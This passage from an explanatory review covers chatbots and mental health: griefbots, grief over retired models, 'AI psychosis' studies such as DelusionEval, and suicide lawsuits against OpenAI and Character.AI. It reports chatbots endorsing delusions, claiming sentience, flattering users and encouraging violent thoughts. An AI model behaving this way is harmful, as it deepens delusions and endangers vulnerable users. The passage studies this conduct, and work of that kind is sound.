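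The lack of evidence matters most for people bereaved by sudden or violent deaths. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* cites estimates that 9.8% of people develop prolonged grief disorder after a natural death, compared with 49% after an unnatural one, such as an accident, suicide or killing. If sudden loss makes people more likely to try a griefbot, as Xygkou and colleagues' interviews suggest, many users will already be at high risk of prolonged grief. A simple survey could then find higher rates of the disorder among griefbot users than among other bereaved people, even if griefbots were helping.

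### Consent, endings and the charge of paternalism

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) contains the most detailed proposals for limiting griefbots. It describes three hypothetical products and how each could hurt someone.

In a story by Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, a woman uploads her dead grandmother's messages to a free app to create a griefbot. While she is cooking her grandmother's carbonara recipe, the griefbot advises her to order the dish from a delivery service instead. She feels she has disrespected her grandmother, but the app gives her no way to delete the griefbot. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think advertising in a dead person's voice threatens that person's dignity. They want companies to retire a griefbot when the person who supplied the data asks, or after a long period without use, and to let the user say a proper goodbye.

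The grandmother had never agreed to any of this. Other scholars have proposed banning griefbots of relatives and friends who did not consent, but Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska consider a ban unworkable, partly because companies would struggle to verify consent. They would instead have the app ask users whether they had ever talked with the person about how he or she wanted to be remembered. This protection is weak because a determined user can carry on regardless of the answer.

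Griefbots can also be forced on the living. In another story, a dying man secretly makes a griefbot of himself and prepays for twenty years. His son does not want to use it but keeps getting reminders, some written by the griefbot. His daughter finds it comforting at first and then exhausting, but the company refuses to switch it off because its contract was with her father. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore want companies to get consent from the people meant to talk to a griefbot, as well as from the person it imitates.

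In the remaining story, a mother prepares a griefbot for her eight-year-old son before she dies. When he speaks of her in the past tense, the griefbot corrects him and says she will always be there. Later it describes meeting him in person. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would restrict griefbots to adults because nobody has shown that they are safe for grieving children.

Such limits may be paternalistic. Nobody needs permission to write to a dead husband or replay his voicemail every night, and mourners already complain that others expect them to stop grieving by a certain date. This objection applies most strongly to Lindemann's proposal to regulate griefbots as medical devices, which Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska reject as too restrictive. They also call it too narrow, because it would cover only griefbots meant to help with grief.

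The objection is much weaker against rules on advertising, deletion and the consent of the living, because these give mourners more control. An age limit is harder to judge. The software engineer in Xygkou and colleagues' study let his daughter talk on special days to the simulation of the grandfather she had never met, and explained what it could not answer. A complete ban would stop this along with much riskier use.

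Any of these rules would also be hard to enforce. OpenAI reportedly cut off Project December, a service that simulates the dead, for breaking its safety guidelines, but the service continued with other technology. Polskie Radio (2025) reports that Hollanek still considers the industry largely unregulated. Rules aimed at griefbot companies would not cover people who create a griefbot by typing a description into a general-purpose chatbot, as most of Li and Lan's participants did.

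### Mourning a chatbot

People can also grieve when a chatbot changes or disappears. The distress can be severe, though it does not qualify as prolonged grief disorder, a diagnosis that requires a person's death. After Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users described their companions as "cold" and "lobotomized". When the companion app Soulmate closed later that year, some users held digital funerals.

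*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied how people in five Reddit communities described the end or disruption of a relationship with a chatbot. The researchers used a language model to search 307,717 posts for these accounts, then analysed about 800 posts by hand. People who gave their chatbot a name and called it a partner or friend tended to describe more intense grief than those who treated it as a tool.

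People's responses depended partly on whether they thought the loss was final. Those who believed they could get their companion back often kept trying to restore it. One user repeatedly fed old conversations and letters into a chatbot, mourned again each time the imitation failed, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop". Those who thought the loss was final more often reflected on it and moved on. This pattern is tentative because the researchers' summary also lists repeated attempts at repair among people who thought the loss was final.

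Psychologists call it "ambiguous loss" when someone is neither fully present nor fully gone. An altered chatbot fits this description well because it may keep its name and still answer, yet seem like a stranger.

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that many users found especially warm. It restored GPT-4o after protests, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who was "in full grief mode" after the first removal and wished for a chance to say goodbye. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

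Researchers disagree about how far grief explains the protests. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets them as a grief reaction rather than a rational judgement that the newer models were worse. But Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a language model to classify 61,846 posts under the hashtag #keep4o and found that users wrote not only about their bond with GPT-4o, but also about whether its replacement did the same job and whether OpenAI had acted reasonably. A user can grieve for GPT-4o and still be right that the new model suits them less well. Because the posts come from a campaign, they cannot show how many GPT-4o users grieved, or for how long.

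Companies sometimes make these changes for safety. OpenAI said one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o was that it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. The switch may produce a safer reply, but the chatbot's manner could change just after a distressed person has confided in it.

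Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that companies should plan for endings, for example by designing a companion to last a limited time and help its user practise skills for human relationships. They developed these ideas as prototypes and have not tested whether they reduce distress. Bereaved people can also face an ending, because a griefbot made inside a general-purpose chatbot can change whenever the company replaces the model. A mourner could then lose a parent's familiar way of speaking for a second time, and the company cannot warn them if it does not know the griefbot exists.

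## What happens when the person is delusional or manic?

Depressed and anxious people usually know that something is wrong, but someone in a psychotic or manic crisis may not. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, which can involve hearing voices, disorganised thinking or delusions. The American Psychiatric Association's manual defines delusions as beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. A manic person may feel better than ever. Mania brings grandiose ideas, extra energy and less need for sleep, according to health advice that the Australian Psychological Society quotes.

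A person who is delusional or manic may never tell a chatbot that they are in distress, and may instead ask it to check a theory, plan a mission or write to the authorities. A kind reply can also go wrong. "It must be frightening to be watched all the time" sounds sympathetic, but it accepts that somebody is watching. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) describes the clinical alternative, non-collusive empathy, which means acknowledging what the person feels without agreeing with the belief, and steering them towards safety and care. A chatbot could begin with "You sound frightened, and you haven't slept."

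Blunt contradiction often fails as well, because the person may become defensive and stop talking. How firmly a chatbot should disagree is not settled. In a sample answer that OpenAI published, ChatGPT tells a terrified user plainly that no aircraft or outside force can steal their thoughts, then offers calming exercises and suggests talking to a doctor or friend. The clinical criteria in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) penalize replies that endorse a delusion, but also replies that call the user's beliefs delusional or a symptom of illness.

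### What "AI psychosis" means

"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a recognised diagnosis. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 article by Østergaard about chatbots becoming a central part of someone's delusions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in association with intensive or prolonged chatbot use. It says "associated" because nobody has established that the chatbot causes the symptoms. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) defines "AI psychosis" much more broadly, as any adverse psychological symptoms after intensive or prolonged use. Counts of "AI psychosis" may therefore cover quite different people, depending on the definition used.

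The label also overstates most reported cases. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reports that these mainly involve delusions, often with grandiose or manic features, but typically without the hallucinations or disordered thinking seen in illnesses such as schizophrenia. People come to believe that they have received a revelation, or that the chatbot is conscious or loves them.

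OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure includes people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT, so it is not an estimate of AI psychosis.

### The feedback loop

The proposed loop resembles *folie à deux*, in which two people come to share a delusion. For example, a user wonders whether a run of coincidences might be a message. The chatbot treats the idea as interesting and suggests a further connection. The user becomes surer and returns with more examples, which give the chatbot more material. Au Yeung and colleagues describe a course that often begins with everyday tasks and moves on to personal or philosophical questions. The user then withdraws from other people and finally asks for help acting on the belief.

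Memory matters because a language model writes each reply from the text in its context window, which limits how much conversation it can take in at once. The original ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the earlier parts of a strange conversation. Some newer models can take in more than a million tokens (words or parts of words), and several chatbots carry details over from one conversation to the next. Models also pick up patterns from this text, so after forty pages about a simulated universe, a model is more likely to continue on that theme.

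Sleep loss may speed this up. It can trigger mania, which in turn reduces the need for sleep, and a chatbot is available all night. Nicholls and colleagues list disrupted sleep, stimulant use and isolation among the circumstances of reported cases. But this part of the explanation relies on case reports, from which we can't tell whether the chatbot or the illness kept the person awake.

### What harmed users' chat logs contain

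For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chatbot conversations of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The Stanford-led team used a language model to label 391,562 messages for 28 kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample by hand.

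Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs and said the user or the user's ideas had grand significance in 37.5%. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages. When users expressed violent thoughts about other people, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged violence in only about a sixth. The researchers recruited people because they had been harmed, so these rates don't apply to ordinary users.

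*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from the same project to test whether the chatbots influenced users or merely echoed them. Its statistical model estimates how much each delusional message raises the odds of another, and how quickly that effect fades. The model includes the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on the user, and the influence of each on its own later messages. When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user, the model fitted the conversations significantly worse.

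Users' effect on the chatbot was strong but brief, fading by half in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long. The chatbot's effect on its own later replies lasted longest, taking about two and a half of its turns to fade by half. Once it had built up over a conversation, this effect was also the largest, equivalent on average to roughly tripling the odds that the next reply would endorse a delusion. Users tended to set off sharp increases, and the chatbot's consistency with its earlier replies sustained them.

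This is the best quantitative evidence for the loop, but it shows only that chatbot messages help to predict what users write next, not that they cause it. The model accounts for earlier delusional messages, but not for a sleepless night or a stopped prescription. Someone becoming manic for other reasons might draw stranger replies from the chatbot and then get worse, but might have got worse whatever it said.

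### Tests with scripted and simulated users

Researchers can't ethically assign people to a chatbot that encourages delusions, so they test only how the chatbot responds. In an early attempt, *The Psychogenic Machine* (September 2025), Au Yeung and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios of 12 messages each and ran them on eight models. They scored replies from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (agreeing with it or adding to it), and the average was 0.91. In 40% of runs, the model never suggested seeking help. Models did worse when the user hinted at a belief or plan instead of stating it. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, at 1.34. Companies have since replaced these models, but later researchers adopted the scoring.

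Aquilina and colleagues used it to separate delusion from distress. They based 30 simulated users on 40 reported cases and wrote two versions of a 16-turn conversation for each user. In both versions, the user became equally distressed and eventually disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an intention to hurt others, but the user held a delusion in only one. The researchers generated 4,200 conversations with six models.

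All six models rarely confirmed anything delusional when the conversation contained no delusion. When it did contain one, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed something delusional in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open-weight models. Those three also became less likely to direct the user to help. In the most dangerous phase, one of them, OLMo-3-7B, directed the user to help in 37.2% of turns when the user was only distressed and in 8.3% when the user was also delusional.

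The smaller models recognized the distress. When the researchers told them to assess it before replying, they rated it as moderate almost equally often in both versions. But they accepted the user's story and replied as if self-harm had a meaning within it, so asking a model to assess distress did little for delusional users. Asking it to check for delusions and draft guidance for its own reply worked better, though some models were poor at detecting delusions, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional turns. *AI Psychosis* (2026), another simulation study, also found that delusional language grew much less when the chatbot's replies took account of how delusional the user's language had become.

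The conversations with these simulated users covered spiritual missions, sentient AI and emotional dependence, but not persecution, a common theme in psychosis. The study also did not cover mania as such, which Weilnhammer and colleagues included in their simulated conversations.

### DelusionEval: replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) uses conversations with real users instead of invented ones. The Stanford-led team took transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and removed identifying details. They cut the transcripts into stretches of up to 20 messages and kept those in which the original chatbot had clearly shown one of 16 behaviours, which produced 589 conversation histories containing 12,591 messages.

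For each message from the user, the model being tested received the real conversation up to that point and wrote a reply. The researchers scored the reply and discarded it, then moved on to the next message in the original transcript. Every model therefore received the same conversations, but no user reacted to the new replies.

Another model, GPT-5.1, rated each reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour being measured. The researchers counted the behaviour as present if the rating reached a cutoff of 5, 7 or 9, depending on the behaviour, and reported the percentage of replies that showed it. In earlier checks, GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of human raters about 80% of the time. Fourteen of the behaviours are warning signs, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest, but a few of these, such as affirming what the user says, are harmless in most conversations. The other two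 behaviours, discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence, are desirable.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Presented itself as sentient | Discouraged self-harm | Discouraged violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% | 14.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% | 20.6% |
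| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% | 3.6% |

Each column uses a different set of histories. Some messages may not have called for a warning about self-harm or violence, so even a perfect model might score below 100% in the last two columns.

The clearest improvement is from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, which almost never endorsed delusions or helped with self-harm or violence. OpenAI also reported improvement after an October 2025 update to GPT-5. It said the update reduced replies that fell short of its mental health guidelines by 65% in everyday use, and that in difficult cases clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o.

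GPT-5.4 still brought up themes such as awakening or consciousness in 41% of the relevant replies. Newer models were not always safer. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so more often than its predecessor. Larger models were not reliably safer either, and giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no clear difference. Moore and colleagues found that a larger Qwen model's reasoning often treated the conversation as fiction or role-play to justify harmful replies. A model can also do well on one measure and badly on another. The small Qwen3.5-9B seldom endorsed delusions but also seldom discouraged self-harm.

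The researchers had picked stretches in which a chatbot behaved badly, so it is misleading that every model did better than the original chatbots on the warning signs. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, improved when rerun. Its rate for the four delusional behaviours combined was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the transcripts, which makes the rerun the fairer baseline for newer models. The original apps may also have used memory or hidden instructions that the test left out, in which case real conversations could go worse than the test suggests. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test the apps people use.

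The material also came from only eighteen people, and some contributed far more than others, but leaving out any one person did not reverse the main comparisons between models. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work. Moore and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that a model is clinically safe.

### Do replies get worse as conversations lengthen?

In DelusionEval, the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation history. GPT-5.4 also showed more delusional behaviour with the longer history, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way in the conversation.

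Nicholls and colleagues found that longer conversations made some models' replies worse and others' better. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The researchers then sent five models test messages, such as a plan to stop taking medication or cut off family. These messages came with no earlier conversation, after the first 50 turns of Lee's conversation or after all of it. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each reply, scored risk and safety from 0 to 3.

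GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the whole conversation, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast's risk score was already 1.65 with no history. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had low risk scores throughout. Their safety scores rose when they were given the first 50 turns, from 1.71 to 2.71 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.96 to 2.79 for Claude.

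The two studies may have measured the same relationship between conversation length and safety at different points. One odd message is little evidence of illness, but Lee's first 50 turns provided plenty. DelusionEval's models usually started with some history, so the extra messages may have added more pressure to go along with the user than new information. Claude's safety score also slipped to 2.47 between 50 and 116 turns. But the studies used different models, scoring and conversations, so this explanation is only a guess.

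Lee's conversations also show that flattery is too narrow a target, because the dangerous replies did not always include praise. The worse models treated the simulation as real. Gemini, for instance, urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, but the reason it gave was that they protected his ability to record glitches in reality. If he decided that they did not, he would have had no reason to continue. GPT-5.2 refused to write a letter explaining the simulation to his family and instead drafted one saying that he was frightened and needed support. Claude admitted that it had encouraged the belief earlier, which explained its change of tone and might make the change feel less like a betrayal.

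Nobody knows whether a real person in Lee's position would have accepted either reply. The raters also counted as safe some replies that described his experiences as symptoms, which would score lower under other clinical criteria. The study used one invented conversation and nearly always one reply to each test message. All five models are now out of date. In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Nicholls says the better results are evidence that safer chatbots are feasible, but warns that features designed to make chatbots more intimate could increase the risk.

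### Cause, aggravation or subject matter?

One explanation is that chatbots only supply the subject of delusions that would have developed anyway. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* recounts that people with psychosis have long believed that radios were listening to them or satellites were spying on them, and a 1919 psychiatric paper described an imaginary "influencing machine". If so, chatbots will change what delusions are about without making psychosis more common or more severe. But the historical comparison is limited because a radio could not respond to a listener's theory with new evidence for it.

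Chatbots may also aggravate an existing illness. Many reported cases involve people with earlier psychotic or mood disorders, and the tests show that some models will confirm a delusion, discourage contact with family or help someone hide beliefs from a psychiatrist. Any of these responses could plausibly worsen an episode or delay treatment. The chat logs fit this explanation well, though they would look much the same if the illness were shaping both the person's messages and the chatbot's replies.

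The claim that chatbots make healthy people psychotic is the hardest to establish. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that keeps inventing new details could draw someone with no psychiatric history into beliefs they would not have reached alone. Supporters of the claim point to people with no such history, but no one has a history of psychosis before their first episode, and early signs are easy to miss. Someone may also start using a chatbot heavily because they are already becoming ill.

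The three explanations could each be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. Case reports and Danish patient records can identify people whose symptoms worsened around the time they used a chatbot, but they can't show how many would have become ill without it. To find that out, researchers would need to follow many people from before their symptoms began and compare those who used chatbots heavily with similar people who did not.

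## What do deaths, lawsuits and patient records prove?

By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in California from people who blame ChatGPT for deaths or psychological injuries. In Denmark, researchers found 38 psychiatric patients whose records were consistent with possible harm from a chatbot. The lawsuits and records describe serious harm and suggest how a chatbot might have contributed, but they can't show how often chatbots cause such harm. No court has decided that a chatbot caused a death in any of the cases described here.

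### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A complaint gives one side's account, usually with the most damaging passages from a much longer conversation. If the defendant asks a judge to dismiss it, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether the law would offer a remedy. The two sides test those facts at trial, but many cases settle before then.

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, survived a motion to dismiss and then settled. Setzer was 14 and had used Character.AI, a companion chatbot made by Character Technologies. In October 2024, Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida, with claims including product liability, negligence and wrongful death. She alleged that the company had made its characters seem human, had not checked users' ages and had given users no way to exclude indecent content.

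The defendants replied that the chatbot was a service and that the First Amendment protects its output as speech. Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. The label "product" matters because, under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless.

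Judge Conway declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, and accepted the product claims only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represented Garcia, interprets the ruling more broadly, as a finding that the output is not protected speech.

JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other suits. Garcia's case therefore led to an influential early ruling on the law, but the court made no finding about why her son died.

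### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they argue in their complaint that OpenAI could have stopped the dangerous conversations or flagged them for human review. They note that the company already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

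OpenAI denied in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT caused the death. It argued that Raine had been having suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The two accounts can overlap, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and also give harmful replies in the same conversation. The number of referrals does not show which replies influenced him.

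Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs' central claim is that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). In a memorandum to the Superior Court of California, their lawyers listed features they considered defects, including constant availability, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, a memory that stored intimate details and a tendency to prolong conversations. Several of these features are also why people find chatbots helpful at night, so the plaintiffs will have to show that the combination was unreasonably dangerous.

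In February 2026, the same court granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits, including the Raines', so that one judge could handle the questions they shared. OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would shield it from strict product liability. The families reply that they are challenging deliberate design choices.

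Some cases are outside this group. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to pause a suit over two deaths, because the state cases would not resolve all the claims in the federal suit. Nine US states have also sued OpenAI.

### The suits filed in June and October 2026

Kristie Carrier, a Canadian, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) summarises the complaint. Alice began using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix computer problems and started telling it about suicidal thoughts in 2024. At first it directed her to a crisis line or emergency services. Her mother alleges that, as OpenAI made ChatGPT sound more human, it began to behave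 like a friend or therapist, criticised Alice's partner and agreed with Alice that crisis lines did not help. She also alleges that Alice disclosed suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation or flagged one for human review.

OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking. It said that the version Alice used is no longer available and that the company has continued to strengthen ChatGPT's replies with advice from mental health experts. This is relevant to the safety of current users but does not answer the claim about Alice. Carrier wants damages, warnings about the product's dangers, and an order that ChatGPT automatically end conversations about self-harm. The Straits Times reports no ruling on her claims.

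In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, which it expected to join the coordinated cases. Charbel Habib is suing over the death of his son Mathias, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. He alleges that over about three months ChatGPT raised bleak philosophical ideas unprompted and convinced Mathias that life was suffering. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, he says the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. He also claims, according to Focal News, that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts in March 2026.

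The family's lawyers say that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. Teenagers can hide suicidal thoughts from everyone, so the lack of a known cause does not show that the chatbot caused his. The full transcripts would be better evidence, because they would show who first raised each idea and how he responded. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so the conversations in March and April must have involved another model. If Habib's account is accurate, the problem continued after GPT-4o's retirement.

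The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, are alive and recovering. Both allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Their lawyers say Hill longed to communicate with someone who had died, and Works wanted an authoritative source of information. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists a fourth private suit filed the same day, *Gates v. OpenAI*. Focal News describes the Habib case as one of the 33 coordinated suits.

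### What a verdict could establish

American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another person's suicide, because they regard it as that person's own act. The families must therefore show that ChatGPT contributed substantially to a death, not merely that it replied badly. In a civil trial, they need only persuade the jury that this is more likely than not.

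A jury could reach that conclusion about one person without knowing whether chatbots raise or lower suicide rates overall. It would hear about that person's history, relationships and conversations in far more detail than any survey records. But lawyers choose which cases to bring and have good reason to choose those with the most disturbing transcripts, so even a series of verdicts against OpenAI would not show how common such cases are.

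The lawsuits may be more useful for the evidence they uncover. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents that researchers rarely see, and these might show what a company knew about a danger, which safeguards it considered and why it rejected them.

### The Danish patient records

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard looked for possible harm in patient records instead of news reports and complaints. The records came from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million people. Between September 2022 and June 2025, 53,974 patients had at least one contact with these services, and staff wrote more than 10.7 million notes about them.

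The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each that ChatGPT suggested. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of them independently read every note and judged whether chatbot use might have contributed to the patient's symptoms, then discussed disagreements until they agreed. They judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm.

Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The other 16 patients were spread across seven categories, including mania, obsessions or compulsions, depression and anxiety. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual cases or giving exact numbers below five. They mention in general terms chatbots that reinforced delusions or mania, helped patients restrict calories, or became part of a compulsive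 search for relief from obsessions. This compulsive search fits the reassurance loop that Zaboski and colleagues proposed for OCD.

The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or relieving loneliness. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks. They based these judgements, like those about harms, on short notes, and did not test whether the patients benefited.

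### Why 38 patients do not give a rate

The 38 patients were 0.07% of the 53,974, or about one in 1,400. The study did not establish how many patients had used a chatbot, and staff did not routinely ask, so this figure is not the risk of using one. If a fifth of the patients had used a chatbot, for example, the 38 would be about 0.35% of those users.

Dividing instead by the 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots gives 30%, which is probably far too high for chatbot users as a whole. A psychiatrist is much more likely to write down that a patient believes ChatGPT is sending secret messages than that the patient used it to plan a meal.

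The study will also have missed cases. Patients may not have mentioned their chatbot use, staff may not have recorded it, and the search covered no brand except ChatGPT. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* points out that even patients who admit to using a chatbot may hide what they told it. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, but the study can't measure how many cases it missed. Mentions of chatbots in the notes became more common over time, and Østergaard attributes part of the increase in harmful cases to greater awareness among staff.

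The records don't establish causation either, as the researchers emphasise, because nobody knows how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot. The definition of possible harm also included cases in which a chatbot was the object of a delusion, so a patient who falsely believed that ChatGPT was spying on them could count as harmed even if it had done nothing to encourage the belief.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* shows how hard it can be to judge a chatbot's role in a patient's illness, even for clinicians who know the patient well. The clinicians did not consider the chatbot the main cause, but thought it was one of several factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and deterioration. A search of records could only classify such a case as compatible with harm or not.

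Østergaard nevertheless argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This argument relies on other evidence about delusions as well as on these 38 patients. It seems reasonable as advice to patients and their doctors, because asking about chatbot use takes little effort and the possible harm is severe. The study itself shows that clinicians were recording suspected harms during ordinary care, and that these extended well beyond psychosis.

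### How many deaths would occur anyway?

The World Health Organization estimates that about 8.9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users. If they died by suicide at the global rate, and chatbots had no effect on anyone, the expected number of deaths among them in a year would be:

1,200,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 = 106,800

That is roughly 107,000 deaths a year, or about 2,050 a week. The real number could be much higher or lower, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and health. But any plausible figure is far larger than the number of lawsuits.

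Many of these people would have talked to ChatGPT about their distress. If only one in 50 had told it about suicidal thoughts, more than 2,100 deaths a year would follow such a conversation, even if the chatbot caused none of them. Some of those conversations would include bad replies. We should therefore expect to see some deaths after bad replies whether or not bad replies cause deaths.

Counting deaths can't reveal a small effect either. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 1,070 more people would die each year. But rounding the global suicide rate from 8.9 to 9 per 100,000 adds 1,200 deaths to the expected total, so the estimate is too imprecise to show an increase that small. A 1% reduction in risk would be just as hard to detect.

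This calculation shows only that a death after a conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence, by itself, that the conversation caused it. OpenAI may still be at fault in a particular case. If a chatbot told someone for months that their family would not understand, it may have harmed them, no matter how many other users die for unrelated reasons.

### What better evidence would look like

Complete transcripts could show whether the person or the chatbot first raised an idea, whether the person's plans became firmer after particular replies, and whether they gave up a plan to call a friend after the chatbot discouraged it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk often develops over days or weeks of use, so a few quoted messages are not enough. But even a complete transcript leaves out most of a person's life, and may not mention an argument at home, a change of medication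 or a friend who stopped calling.

Transcripts also need a comparison group. Researchers could match people who died with users of the same age and sex who had disclosed equally serious suicidal thoughts and survived, then have raters score both sets of conversations without knowing who died. In an invented example, the chatbot discouraged outside help in 40 of 200 conversations before a death and in 20 of 200 conversations with survivors. The odds of such a reply would be 40 to 160 and 20 to 180, giving an odds ratio of 2.25. That ratio would be a serious warning, but people who were more determined to die might also have prompted worse replies from the chatbot.

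Researchers could account for some of these differences by comparing each person with themselves, checking whether they used a chatbot more heavily, or received worse replies, in the day before a suicide attempt than on earlier days. Their upbringing, diagnosis and personality would be the same on all of those days. But suicidal intent can rise within an hour, so a sudden crisis could explain both the heavier use and the attempt.

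With consent and strict privacy controls, researchers could link data on chatbot use to hospital records and death registers, which contain outcomes that chat logs lack. Their studies could then include people who never sued, spoke to a journalist or told a doctor about the chatbot.

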